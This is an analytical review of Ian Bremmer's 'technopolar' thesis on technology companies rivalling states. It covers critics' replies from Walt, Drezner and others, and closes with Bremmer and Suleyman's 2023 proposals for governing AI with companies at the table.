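# Ian Bremmer's "The Technopolar Moment": technology companies as rivals to states, 2021 to 2026

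## The 2021 essay: why technology companies might count as powers, and three futures

The American political scientist Ian Bremmer published the essay "The Technopolar Moment" in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2021. Bremmer founded Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, and GZERO Media, a news company it owns. He argued that a handful of large technology companies had begun to rival states for influence over world affairs, so a forecast of the next ten or twenty years that looked only at the United States, Europe and China would miss some of the main players. He sketched three futures, depending on which kind of company prevailed.

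The title plays on *polarity*, the term that scholars of international relations use for the number of leading powers. The Cold War system was bipolar, led by the United States and the Soviet Union. After the Soviet collapse it was unipolar, led by the United States alone. A system with several powers of similar weight, as in Europe before 1914, is multipolar. These terms traditionally refer to countries, and "technopolar" extends the idea to technology companies.

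The essay also relies on the idea of sovereignty, meaning final authority to make and enforce rules within some domain. Textbooks trace the modern version to the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, which ended the Thirty Years' War and, on the usual account, gave each ruler final authority inside his own borders. Historians argue about how much of this the treaties contain, but Bremmer's argument depends only on the textbook account. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, his summary of the essay, Bremmer says states have been in charge of war and peace, public goods, lawmaking, and the movement of information, goods and people for nearly four centuries, and he asks whether they still control all of these alone.

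### Who governs digital space

In *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order*, a video talk on the essay, Bremmer (2021) said he had never thought of oil companies or banks as geopolitical actors because they do business in physical space, where governments regulate them, well or badly. An oil company, however rich, drills in some country's ground, and that country's government can tax it, license it or expel it.

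Much of what technology companies sell is access to a place they made themselves, which Bremmer calls digital space. Facebook's staff decide what a post may contain, which posts the ranking algorithm shows to whom, what happens to the data, and who loses an account. The company both builds the space and sets its rules, which nobody voted for. Those rules also have a large effect on ordinary politics. In an extract in Democracy Digest's *A 'Technopolar Moment'?*, Bremmer points out that in many democracies a politician's following on Facebook and Twitter unlocks the money and support needed to win office.

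Bremmer's other argument is that societies increasingly depend on these companies for essential services, both online and offline, such as cloud computing, telecommunications, logistics and payments. In China, he notes, Alibaba and Tencent dominate payment systems, social media, video streaming, e-commerce and logistics. Control of digital space lets a company make the rules there, and a government will find it harder to punish the company for how it makes them if the company also supplies the country's payment system or the government's own servers. On Bremmer's account, both kinds of power grow simply because more of life moves online.

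Bremmer acknowledges that powerful companies are not new, citing the East India Company, Exxon, the German chemical combine IG Farben, and tycoons such as Andrew Carnegie and J. P. Morgan. He argues that all of them worked in physical space and through governments, which stayed at least nominally in charge even when a company had captured their policy. This distinction fits Exxon well, but it fits the East India Company less well, since the Company fielded its own army, governed much of India, and by most ordinary tests looked more like a state than Facebook does. The contrast still holds because the Company had its powers under a charter from the English crown, and Parliament could take them away, as it eventually did. No government chartered Facebook to decide what two or three billion people may post. The novelty in Bremmer's argument therefore lies in where the companies' authority comes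 from rather than in how much power they have.

He calls the result only "a form of sovereignty". In a passage that Joel Mathis quotes in The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?*, Bremmer allows that the companies face constraints on their power and answer to shareholders, employees, users and advertisers. He also grants that the nation-state is not about to disappear. But he rejects the older picture of companies as "pawns their government masters can move around on a geopolitical chessboard", a line that a blogger quotes in *This year puts Bremmer on Tech companies and geopolitics in a different light* (2022). Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023), a one-page definition of the concept, makes a stronger claim, that the largest firms have "effectively become independent, sovereign actors" in the digital realms they created.

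### January 6 and SolarWinds

Bremmer rests the argument on two episodes, both recent when he wrote.

On 6 January 2021 supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol while Congress was certifying his election defeat. Within days Facebook and Twitter had suspended the sitting president's accounts. Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network popular with the rioters, from their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it. Axios' *Treating tech giants as nation-states* (2021) recounts that the payment processors PayPal and Stripe cut off accounts with ties to the riot. No court or agency ordered any of this. Bremmer says he first noticed the phenomenon then, when the companies acted and Congress, the executive and the judiciary "all failed to act". He adds that even the later arrests relied on what the rioters had posted on social media.

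Bremmer overstates the first half of that claim. The House of Representatives impeached Trump on 13 January, one week after the riot, though the Senate later acquitted him. But the companies acted faster, and their decisions took effect at once.

Parler is the better of the two examples. When Twitter suspends a user, even a president, it looks a lot like a newspaper declining to print a letter. Parler was a separate business with its own rules about speech, and it went offline because three other companies withdrew the app stores and servers it needed. Its case involves both of Bremmer's grounds, the power to set rules and the control of things others can't do without. Parler returned about a month later with a new host. Axios notes that many critics hold Facebook partly to blame for the riot, since people used the platform to organize it. That criticism is compatible with Bremmer's argument,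 because he says in the talk that he is addressing who made the decisions, not whether they were responsible. If a company helped to cause a crisis of state and then helped to end it, that would, if anything, strengthen his case.

The other episode is the SolarWinds breach of 2020. Russian hackers put malicious code into an update of network-management software from SolarWinds, a Texas company, and its customers, including several US government agencies, installed it. Bremmer wrote that Microsoft, not the National Security Agency or the military's Cyber Command, "first discovered and cut off the intruders". In fact, the security company FireEye discovered the breach after finding the hackers in its own network, and made it public in December 2020. Microsoft helped with the response by helping to seize the web domain through which the hackers sent their commands. The error does little to weaken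 Bremmer's argument, since FireEye was also a private company.

SolarWinds supports a narrower conclusion than Parler does. It shows that private firms could see and do things in defence of the United States that the government's own agencies had not managed, and that the government depended on this capability. It doesn't show that the firms had final authority, since nobody at Microsoft told the National Security Agency what it was allowed to do. A state can rely heavily on a contractor and remain sovereign, as the United States has long done with aircraft makers. The evidence that companies *rule* anything comes almost entirely from January 2021.

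### Globalists, national champions and techno-utopians

If technology companies are powers, their aims matter. Bremmer observes that political scientists sort governments into democracies, autocracies and hybrids but have no comparable categories for technology companies, beyond assuming that they want to make money. He proposes sorting the companies by their relation to the state.

Globalists want to sell worldwide and to be left alone. Bremmer sees this as an outgrowth of Silicon Valley's libertarianism, but he is skeptical of that libertarianism. In the talk he describes companies that lobby hard enough to write the rules by which governments will regulate them, and so keep their monopolies. His examples of globalists in the essay are Apple, Facebook and Google, and in the talk they are Apple and, for China, Tencent, which runs the messaging and payment app WeChat.

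National champions align themselves with their home government and benefit from it. Bremmer compares them to Lockheed, the American arms maker, in the twentieth century. These companies expect a fragmented world and invest accordingly. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, is the clearest case, and the essay adds SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Among American firms, Bremmer says Microsoft leans this way, as do Amazon "to a degree" and Google "a little bit".

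Techno-utopians expect technology to take over much of what states do. They are people more than firms, and the essay describes the group as centred on the personalities and ambitions of chief executives. It names Elon Musk, who wants to settle Mars and link computers to human brains, as the most recognizable. In the talk, Bremmer starts instead with Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, whom he describes as thinking that the money of the future will not come from governments. He also cites some of Musk's work in space and some of what Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg says about the metaverse, the immersive virtual world Zuckerberg was then promoting.

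It is hard to assign each company to a single type. Google is a globalist in the essay but leans slightly toward the national champions in the talk. Facebook is a globalist company whose leader is a techno-utopian some of the time. Axios, reporting on the essay, listed Microsoft with Apple among the firms that aim to be global players, while Bremmer was calling Microsoft closer to a national champion. He says that the types are tendencies and that companies, like countries, are hard to classify neatly. That is reasonable as description, but it is a problem for a forecast that depends on which type "wins", because a company like Microsoft or Google could flourish in almost any outcome and each side could claim the result.

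The Chinese examples raise another difficulty, because the typology sorts companies by what they want from the state, and the state may have aims of its own. Tencent, for example, can act as a globalist only as long as Beijing allows it. Bremmer says China once had its own techno-utopian, Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. In November 2020, less than two weeks after Ma criticized financial regulators in a speech, Chinese authorities halted the share offering of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, and he largely vanished from public life. "He ain't there anymore," Bremmer said in Marketplace's *Are tech companies influencing politics more than governments* (2021). He thought Beijing had learned from the Soviet collapse never to let political reform accompany economic reform, and was now learning from the West what happens to a country that lets technology companies operate freely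 in the market.

### Three futures

Bremmer asked whether the internet would fragment, with companies serving the goals of the states where they reside; whether Big Tech would "decisively wrest control of digital space from governments" and become a truly global force; or whether a techno-elite would replace the state altogether and provide the public goods that governments once did. He quotes the original wording in his 2025 follow-up, which the newsletter TEW List reposted as *The Clash of Governments and Big Tech*. He says more about each future in the talk.

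**The globalists win** only if companies keep capturing their regulators and governments fail to enlist them for national purposes. In this future, making technology for a world market remains a viable business, and the United States and China avoid a technology cold war. Apple, Google, Facebook and Tencent gain. Bremmer doesn't name losers, but Huawei and SMIC are the natural candidates, since a home government's favour is worth less when markets stay open.

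Europe does well here, which is a little surprising because it has no technology giants of its own. In a passage reprinted by The Living Library, Bremmer says bluntly that European companies lack the size and influence to compete. But he argues that somebody still has to write rules for a global market, and that the Europeans would do this better and more thoughtfully than the Americans or the Chinese. He doesn't address why a good regulator should count for more if the companies have captured regulation. Perhaps a global company would rather follow one decent rulebook than a dozen conflicting ones, and Brussels is the most likely to write one.

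**The national champions win.** Beijing keeps pressing its private sector until every firm complies, and Washington increasingly does the same. This is the easiest of the three futures to imagine, because its conditions are political and two governments can create them on purpose. Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei are well placed. Apple designs in California, assembles in China and sells in both countries, so it is badly placed unless the two governments tolerate each other. The United States and China fight a technology cold war, which leaves Europe very little room to act independently and forces everyone else to align with one side.

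Mathis, in The Week, took this to be roughly what Bremmer expected, with the companies ending up as power players in the rivalry between the United States and China. Bremmer's other statements at the time suggest otherwise. In a December 2021 speech, which his own company summarized in GZERO Media's *State of the world with Ian Bremmer*, he doubted that the two countries were in a new cold war. He thought both governments would be too busy at home, Washington with a broken political system and Beijing with indebted companies and an ageing population. He expected this to leave room for European, Japanese, Canadian and Indian leaders, and for technology companies.

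**The techno-utopians win.** Bremmer finds this one hard to play out, because so much depends on what they win at.

A central bank has influence because people hold and borrow the currency it issues, so a change in its interest rate affects mortgages and business loans. If people save and pay in cryptocurrency instead, the bank loses some of that influence. The United States has more to lose than any other country because the dollar is the world's main reserve currency. Other countries' central banks hold it, and much of world trade uses it. If the dollar lost that role, Bremmer says, America would look like a country in decline.

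In another future, the metaverse becomes a place where people spend much of their lives and no government has authority. People then expect less of their governments, federal power weakens, and either corporations write the social contract or nobody does. Bremmer expects much more inequality in such a world. According to Mathis, he imagined in the essay that patriotism would become "moot" and Facebook would replace the public square, civil society and the social safety net.

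The winners would be founders such as Musk, Buterin and Zuckerberg. National champions would presumably suffer, since the state, their best customer, would be shrinking. In the talk Bremmer gives Europe no part in this future and says nothing direct about relations between the United States and China, but his remarks on the dollar suggest that the United States would lose more, because it issues the reserve currency. China had already reined in Ma, and its central bank had declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal in September 2021, a month before the essay came out. If the techno-utopians won everywhere except China, the result would look to Washington much like a Chinese victory.

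This future is easy to confuse with the globalist one, in which companies run digital space while governments still pave roads and pay pensions. In the techno-utopian future, companies take over that work too, or it goes undone. The 2021 essay makes this difference clearer than Bremmer's later *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, which describes the globalist future as companies displacing governments as "the principal sovereigns of a globalized digital order" and the techno-utopian one as state dominance giving way to "a new order led by tech firms".

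Bremmer assigns no probabilities to the three futures and gives only a loose timeframe, which is ten to twenty years in the talk and "the next decade" in GZERO's account of the December speech. Each future describes the world to expect if one kind of company prevails, and he said in the talk that it was too early to tell who would win. A mixture of the three was always possible, and by 2025 he had concluded that none of them had quite come about.

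Eurasia Group was less guarded in its annual list of top political risks, published on 3 January 2022, which ranked "Technopolar world" second, behind the failure of China's zero-Covid policy. The firm's *Technopolar World* (2022) said that states "will fail to halt this trend". Eurasia Group expected new European laws on big technology companies that year, more American antitrust cases, continued pressure from Beijing and new limits on data exports in India, but it dismissed these as rear-guard actions that would not threaten the companies' profits or influence "anytime soon". It argued that even Xi Jinping faced a dilemma, because China's economy needed the companies he saw as a threat.

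The essay presents the companies as formidable. The risk report adds that they are bad at governing, like a developing country that has grown rich faster than it has built institutions. Eurasia Group predicted that this weakness would lead in 2022 to worse disinformation before the American midterm elections, more friction between the United States and China over data, AI and cybersecurity, and disruption in the supply of semiconductors.

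## The replies of 2021 and 2022: do states still hold the decisive power?

Before Eurasia Group predicted that states would fail to halt the trend, Stephen Walt, a prominent professor of international relations at Harvard, had already replied to Bremmer's essay in *Foreign Policy* on 8 November 2021, arguing that states would probably prevail. His conclusion is no surprise, since he is a realist. Realists treat states as the main actors in world politics because no higher authority exists to protect anyone. However, Bremmer had already accepted some of Walt's reasons.

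### What companies owe to states

Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) reprints the core of Walt's reply. He observes that the number of independent states has grown steadily since 1945 because peoples still want the security and autonomy that self-government brings, and he suggests asking Kurds or Palestinians what life is like without it. He adds that when something goes badly wrong, as on 11 September 2001 or in the financial crisis of 2008, people turn to their government, not to Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, or Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder. After January 6, the companies moved first against accounts and apps, but police and the National Guard had cleared the Capitol, so Bremmer's own example of an emergency fits Walt's argument better than Bremmer allows.

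Walt adds that governments grant companies their privileges. The law lets a company own property and sue in its own name, and it limits what shareholders can lose. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

Section 230 also protects platforms that remove material in good faith, which bears on Bremmer's best evidence. American law left Facebook and Twitter free to suspend Trump. When Parler sued Amazon to get its servers back, a federal judge declined on 21 January 2021 to order Amazon to restore them. The companies did decide for themselves, as Bremmer says, but they could do so because the law left the decision to them. Congress could narrow Section 230, though the First Amendment would limit its power to tell platforms what to carry.

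Bremmer had conceded the general point before Walt made it. In October 2021 he called corporations "state creations" and noted that the servers, data centres, money and people behind digital space are all in territory that some state controls. He concluded that states "do have levers to rein in Big Tech" and that the companies' move into the work of governments was partly a policy choice. He thought each country's capabilities and politics would determine whether its government could and would use them.

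The remaining disagreement is about the economic cost of restraining technology companies. In the essay, as excerpted by Democracy Digest, Bremmer asks whether countries that break up or clamp down on their biggest technology firms can still profit from the next phase of the digital revolution, or whether the effort will backfire. He expected the European Union to find out soon. A government that has the power to restrain these firms may still choose not to use it if doing so would make the country poorer.

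Bremmer didn't hold this position consistently. GZERO Media (2021) summarized his television programme of 28 October with the claim that no government has the toolbox to deal with Big Tech, which is hard to reconcile with his remark about levers the same month. Walt's reply is a stronger objection to the television version.

### The chip ban on Huawei

Walt's main example of a state using its power is Huawei, which couldn't get the chips it needed because the United States blocked the sales. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which American firms may not sell certain goods without a licence. Huawei could still buy chips made elsewhere, so in 2020 Washington extended the restrictions to foreign chips made with American technology. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's most advanced processors, stopped supplying it that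 September. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021.

The US restrictions on Huawei look less successful over the longer term. Ryan and Burman (2024), in *The United States–China 'tech war'*, found that listing Huawei and more than 150 affiliates had largely cut the company off from high-end American technology, but that the consequences were not what Washington had intended or expected. Huawei appeared to have kept its position. A state's power to block sales therefore does not guarantee the result it wants.

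Huawei is also an awkward counterexample to Bremmer, since he had classed it as a national champion. One state attacking a company that another state backs is what he predicted for a future of national champions. Huawei's American suppliers are better evidence for Walt. Intel and Qualcomm kept a lucrative market selling Huawei processors for phones and computers under special exemptions, but lost it when the American government revoked the exemptions in 2024. In GZERO Media's *US revokes permission to sell chips to Huawei*, an analyst at Bremmer's own firm says Washington wanted to stifle Chinese technological advancement even at some cost to American companies.

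### Is digital space optional?

Walt writes, "Physical space is essential; digital space is optional". The British technology investor Matt Clifford, in *The State vs Big Tech vs Blockchains*, identifies this as the central point of the reply. Everyone has to live somewhere, and whoever controls that place can tax them, arrest them or send them to war.

This is plainly right about a person, but weaker about a modern government, which can't easily opt out of the payment systems and cloud servers it runs on. That dependence was half of Bremmer's argument. Walt would do better to say that digital space has a physical location. The political scientist Daniel Drezner takes up this idea in a 2024 review essay, reprinted by Al Majalla as *The new empires of the Internet Age*. One of the books he reviews, *Underground Empire* by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, cites a former National Security Agency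 employee who said that the American government quietly encouraged telecommunications firms to route international traffic through switches in the United States, where it was easier to spy on. If so, the government was using physical cables to shape the supposedly separate digital realm from early on.

### Drezner: how much capital depends on the state

Drezner, who teaches at Tufts University, had already attacked the thesis directly in late 2022, just after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Sargent (2022), *The hidden danger lurking behind Elon Musk's Twitter takeover*, a *Washington Post* column, presented the purchase as the latest sign of technopolarity and attributed the idea to "experts". Drezner followed the column's link and found only one expert, Bremmer.

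His reply, *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*, draws on the year's news, starting with TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. When the Trump administration tried to force the app's sale to an American buyer in 2020, Beijing asserted control to prevent it, giving little weight to ByteDance's wishes. A TikTok insider told the *Washington Post* that the Chinese government "would rather have the company die than have it sold".

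Drezner then turns to the American controls of October 2022, which restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Washington imposed them even though they hurt firms such as Apple and Intel, which Bremmer would call globalist. Carnegie Endowment's *US-China Technological Decoupling* (2022), published that April, had already called the American government a primary driver of the separation between the two countries' technology industries, through export controls, forced divestments, visa bans and tariffs.

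Bremmer had already offered an answer, writing that as the two countries decouple, "companies that can recast themselves as national champions are rewarded". Drezner quotes the line but thinks it undermines Bremmer's argument. If firms change their business to suit governments, he says, the result looks like great-power politics in a new venue. Drezner has a point, because Bremmer's three futures include one in which states win, so an event can fit Bremmer's forecast and still be evidence against calling the moment "technopolar".

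Drezner considered the remaining group, the techno-utopians, the distinctive part of the theory. To him, Musk seemed constrained by states. Musk had needed Saudi money to buy Twitter, which raised the prospect of an American national-security review. Tesla, his car company, had large investments in China, and Drezner suspected that this explained some of Musk's remarks about Taiwan. When the European commissioner Thierry Breton reminded Musk that in Europe "the bird will fly by our rules", he didn't reply. Drezner concluded that Musk was trying not to anger governments he couldn't safely ignore, rather than playing them off against each other.

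Craig Kafura of the Chicago Council on Global Affairs had argued more generally a year earlier, in the Star Tribune's *Big Tech is a growing geopolitical force*, that a company operating in many countries is "beholden to multiple governments". This is a problem for Bremmer's globalists, whose reach is supposed to be their strength, because each government can take away their access to its market.

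Bremmer read the same facts differently. He told Sargent that Musk's "geopolitical business models are in conflict with each other", which is close to what Drezner says. But he also pointed out that the Pentagon had to negotiate with Musk over satellite internet for Ukraine, and he expected such negotiations to become normal and to include threats to withdraw government contracts. The need to negotiate suggests that the government couldn't simply command Musk, although threatening to cancel a contract is also ordinary behavior for a customer.

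Drezner's evidence about Meta is less useful. He notes that its shares had plunged in 2022 and that young people were leaving Facebook. This suggests that corporate power may not last, but customers and investors caused Meta's decline, so it is weak evidence about whether states are in charge.

Drezner's last argument is historical. In the early 1970s Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye edited *Transnational Relations and World Politics*, a collection of studies of multinational companies, foundations, churches and other bodies that deal with each other across borders without going through governments. Drezner says decades of scholarship followed showing that such bodies could matter without transforming world politics. He grants that some multinationals exert power "for a generation or two". He also grants that the argument for a transformation might have "more juice this time around", but he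 doubts it. The precedent is a reason to be wary of the word "moment", but it can't settle the matter, because the companies of 1971 didn't run the places where people argued about politics.

Joel Mathis, in The Week, had put the objection more simply in 2021. Governments can limit technology companies or break them up, and so far no company can do the same to a government. Apple had just removed a Koran app from its Chinese store at Beijing's request. Mathis also doubted that Mark Zuckerberg would ever build roads, pay pensions or raise an army.

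### Khanna and Srinivasan: power to the protocols

In December 2021, Parag Khanna, a writer on geopolitics, and Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor, raised a different objection in *Great protocol politics*. They argued that both states and companies were losing power to the internet itself, especially to decentralised protocols such as Bitcoin and Ethereum.

A protocol here is a set of rules that many independent computers follow. In Bitcoin, thousands of machines keep copies of the same ledger, and a payment goes through only if the sender signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Bitcoin has no head office or manager for a state to regulate or threaten. Khanna and Srinivasan think protocols therefore avoid the weaknesses that Bremmer and Walt both see in the technology giants, which are mostly based in the United States or China and rely on those countries' courts to enforce contracts.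 They argue that a protocol can protect property and enforce agreements across borders without any court, because force can't solve the mathematics behind the encryption.

Khanna and Srinivasan also answer Walt on territory. People must live somewhere, they argue, but can increasingly choose where. Estonia, Portugal, the United Arab Emirates and others already offer special visas to attract mobile workers, and Khanna and Srinivasan cite nine million Americans living abroad, twice as many as a decade before. They expect smaller countries to use neutral protocols for trade and payments, and so avoid choosing between the United States and China.

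The American example is weak because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. The argument about encryption is also incomplete, since a government that can't break a key can still jail the person who holds it. But events in 2021 partly supported Khanna and Srinivasan. China shut down its Bitcoin miners, who had supplied much of the network's computing power, but this only drove Bitcoin mining out of the country, and the network recovered within months as mining moved elsewhere. Khanna and Srinivasan also disclosed a financial interest, having backed tokens issued in the names of Miami and New York.

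Bremmer included cryptocurrency among his techno-utopian possibilities. His firm, Eurasia Group, went further in January 2022, arguing that governments would struggle to control decentralised platforms because their regulatory tools depend on having an intermediary, such as a bank, to hold responsible.

Clifford agreed with much of the protocol argument but thought it too confident. Chips have to be made somewhere, and states had so far controlled their distribution well. Code also needs people to accept its results. Clifford cites an essay by Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin on how a community's sense of fairness tends to override even hard-coded outcomes. Ethereum's users did this in 2016, when most of them adopted a rewritten ledger to undo a large theft. People also rarely move, even when they would gain a lot of money. Clifford points to research finding that few rich people move in response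 to tax rises.

He also thought states would be good at absorbing the new technology, because most customers aren't ideologically committed to decentralisation and will use whatever is easiest. For many that is Coinbase, an American exchange that holds their cryptocurrency for them. Coinbase is a regulated public company, which a state can easily co-opt. He expected states, corporations and protocols to "co-evolve" rather than destroy one another. Alex Pentland of MIT, commenting on Walt's reply for the Boston Global Forum, likewise called the choice between states and technology a "false dichotomy", since without its technology China would have less influence abroad and less control at home.

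The prediction that states and technology companies will adapt to each other is probably the safest anyone made in the debate, and for that reason it does the least to settle it. States and companies also adapted to each other in the age of railways. Bremmer and Walt disagree about which side would have to do most of the adapting.

### Influence, independence and rivalry

Much of the disagreement comes from a passage of the essay that Drezner quotes at length, in which Bremmer makes three claims of different strength. He says that technology companies are shaping "the global environment in which governments operate", that they made their own decisions after the Capitol riot without any government asking them to, and that it is time to think of the biggest as "similar to states". A company might influence world politics while doing whatever its government asks, as many arms makers have. It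 might also act independently without being anything like a state's equal, as a large charity does.

Nobody in this debate denies that the companies have influence. Drezner says outright that he isn't denying it, and Mathis speaks of their enormous power. In a December 2021 speech reported in GZERO Media's *The next great game* (2021), Bremmer asked sceptics whether the American president or Meta's chief executive would do more to sway the midterm elections. Even if they answered "Meta's chief executive", they would only be granting the company influence, which they already accept. Newspaper owners have also swung elections, and nobody counted them as great powers.

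The evidence is most mixed on whether companies act independently of states. Walt holds that companies act on their own only within limits that governments set, and Drezner accepts some independent effect but thinks it gives way under pressure. Deciding between them and Bremmer would require a case in which a company and a government want different things and the government cares about the outcome. January 2021 isn't quite such a case, because the American government had no agreed position for the companies to defy. The absence of a government order doesn't prove much about independence either, since a company may comply in advance to avoid one.

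A better case came in the spring of 2020, when Britain and France wanted apps that would trace Covid contacts through a central database. Apple's restrictions on Bluetooth kept such apps from working properly on iPhones. France publicly asked Apple to lift the restrictions, but Apple didn't. Britain abandoned its app in June and adopted the system that Apple and Google had designed. Two wealthy states had failed to get their way in a public health emergency. In China, the state has prevailed, from Ant's cancelled share offering to the Koran app. The Al Majalla essay draws a similar contrast from Anu Bradford's book *Digital Empires*, saying that Beijing cowed its firms while American firms have been more willing to fight Washington over data privacy. Bremmer's claim of independence sometimes holds for American companies dealing with democracies.

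Walt, Drezner and Mathis reject the claim of rivalry. Khanna and Srinivasan also reject it, but because they expect the companies to decline along with the states. Part of the disagreement is over how to compare companies with states. Mathis's remark about roads and armies is a good reply to the claim that the companies are "similar to states", but a weak reply to the claim that they "rival them for geopolitical influence", because a company can frustrate a foreign policy without building roads or raising an army.

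To establish rivalry in the stronger sense, Bremmer would need a case in which a major government used its best tools to pursue something it regarded as vital and lost to a company. The contact-tracing dispute falls short because neither government tried to compel Apple by law. Drezner wrote in a 2024 essay that states will be able to press firms into compliance on "core national interests". This is a fair test only if the critics say beforehand which interests are core. Otherwise, they can claim that any interest on which a state gives way was never core. Anyone would count war as a core interest, so Musk's control of Ukraine's satellite internet was a harder case for the critics than his purchase of Twitter.

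## "The AI Power Paradox" (2023): a plan to govern AI with companies at the table

In *Who runs the world?*, the written version of his 2023 TED talk, Bremmer uses the war in Ukraine as an example. He credits Western technology companies with fending off Russian cyberattacks and keeping Ukraine's leaders in contact with their soldiers. Without them, he says, Russia would have cut the country off within weeks and won the war. Nobody can test that claim. Most of these companies were helping a government that Washington also supported, so the example is better evidence that states depended on the companies than that the two were rivals.

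In the talk, Bremmer described world politics as several overlapping orders. The United States alone leads the security order, since no other country can send forces to every part of the world. The United States, China, the European Union, Japan and India, among others, share the economic order. In the digital order, which is still forming, companies make the rules. This account is easier to defend than the claim that companies are "similar to states", because the Pentagon can keep its supremacy while Meta decides who may speak on Facebook. Bremmer reserved the phrase "technopolar order" for a future in which the digital order dominates the others. He mentioned AI only near the end, as one of the things that would decide whether that happened.

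In August 2023 Bremmer published another *Foreign Affairs* essay, this one entirely about AI. *The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) argued that AI companies already held a kind of power that governments would struggle to take back, and proposed new international bodies in which those companies would take part. Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and by then ran Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi. In the PBS interview *Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman on the Race to Regulate AI* (2023), Bremmer said he had not felt able to write the essay alone because he was a political scientist, not a technologist.

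### What the paradox is

The paradox, as Bremmer and Suleyman state it, is that AI creates problems for governments that get harder to solve as time passes, because AI improves so fast. The European Union took a decade or more to regulate social media and data collection, but the platforms were still recognisably the same businesses when the rules arrived. AI changes too quickly for such a delay. OpenAI's first language model, released in 2018, had 117 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Five years later, GPT-4 reportedly had more than a trillion. Bremmer and Suleyman predicted that the models would be unrecognisable by 2026, when the EU's AI Act would first apply in full.

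The "power" in the title means control of the technology. Outside China, a handful of companies decided what AI models could do, who could use them and where. Only those companies understood most of what they were building. Governments therefore had to solve an increasingly hard problem with little knowledge of it or control over it.

In GZERO Media's *Can the world learn how to govern artificial intelligence*, Bremmer describes the paradox differently, calling AI too powerful to govern easily and too beneficial to ban. That is true of many technologies, and it is less interesting than the *Foreign Affairs* version, which implies that delay does more harm with AI than with other things governments regulate. Bremmer and Suleyman thought that governments that didn't catch up soon might never do so.

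"The AI Power Paradox" expresses less confidence that the same few companies will stay in charge, since cheap copying and open development might let many smaller players overtake them. It says that "either way" the AI revolution will take place outside government. That may be true, but the two possibilities call for different remedies, because inviting a handful of companies to help govern AI is useful only if they are still in control of it.

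### Technoprudentialism

Bremmer and Suleyman called their approach technoprudentialism, after macroprudential regulation in finance. A macroprudential regulator watches the financial system as a whole, because banks that each look sound may all hold the same bad mortgages. A technoprudential regulator would similarly look for risks that AI poses to global stability, and try to reduce them before they cause harm without stifling innovation.

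"The AI Power Paradox" sets out five principles. Governance should be *precautionary*, requiring developers to show that a system is safe above some reasonable threshold. It should be *agile*, changing as the technology changes, and *inclusive*, bringing in companies along with scientists, trade unions and civil society. It should be *impermeable*, because a single dangerous model from the worst-governed country or company could do damage everywhere. The rules would therefore have to cover every country and the whole supply chain from chips to users, and the system would have to be easy to join and hard to leave. Finally, governance should be *targeted*, with different tools for different dangers and with regulators who can examine the models directly.

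Agility and impermeability conflict, because an agreement that nearly every country has joined and none can easily leave is about the slowest kind of rule to change. Bremmer and Suleyman want both but don't explain how to achieve them together.

Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) adds that such governance would sit "above" geopolitics, as financial regulation largely does, because everyone recognises it as too important a public good to be subject to it. Technical bodies don't always stay above geopolitics, however. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes increasingly contentious leadership elections at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency concerned with the internet, where American, European and Chinese ideas of regulation conflict. Carnegie expected the same split over AI.

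### What a seat at the table means

Bremmer and Suleyman wanted companies to take part in international summits and be "signatories to any agreements on AI", but not to have the rights of states. Governments would decide some matters alone and always keep a final veto over policy. The two men argued that any system that leaves out the people who control AI will fail, and that companies that help write rules early are less likely to overstep and provoke harsh ones later.

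Bremmer sounded less certain when he spoke to PBS the week the essay appeared. He called for a "hybrid model" of companies and governments but said he didn't know whether that meant companies signing treaties. But in December, he and his co-author wrote in the IMF's *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023) that governments should make companies parties to international agreements, though they acknowledged that this was nearly unprecedented.

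A treaty is an agreement between states or international organisations, so a company can't ordinarily be a party to one. Companies and governments have jointly endorsed looser documents, such as the 2019 Christchurch Call against terrorist content online. In May 2024 sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, which is about as close as anyone has come to what Bremmer and Suleyman proposed. But those commitments were voluntary, and the two had said that voluntary pledges are no substitute for binding law. Bremmer's firm, Eurasia Group, was more pessimistic in *Ungoverned AI*, part of its list of risks for 2024, where it expected governments and companies to defect from non-binding agreements as the rewards for doing so grew.

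Bremmer and Suleyman don't say whether each state would have its own veto or states would hold one collectively. If each state had its own, Washington or Beijing could block any action against one of its companies, and the system would no longer be impermeable. If states held the veto collectively, a government could be bound by a decision it opposed, which neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept.

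### Three proposed regimes

They proposed at least three institutions, each with an existing model.

A scientific body would establish facts about AI for governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. Bremmer often points out that nearly every country now accepts the same figure for global warming, despite disinformation about it. The IPCC assesses research that scientists have already published, but Suleyman wanted a more intrusive panel for AI. He told PBS that it should have access to all the largest laboratories, test and audit their models, and share the weaknesses it found with other developers.

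Under the second proposal, the United States and China would limit their competition by methods taken from arms control. A third party might monitor the advanced chips and data centres that AI depends on, much as inspectors once counted missiles. Hardware is the sensible place to start, since a data centre is much harder to hide than a file. At a discussion in September 2023, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Series on Emerging Technology, U.S. Foreign Policy, and World Order*, Suleyman called the American restrictions on chip sales to China "a declaration of economic war" but also a great lever for bringing Beijing to negotiate. He thought China could not make its own replacements for at least five years, and so could not train models several generations beyond GPT-4. Chinese developers have since come much closer to the frontier than he expected, which suggests that controlling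 chips gives less leverage than he hoped.

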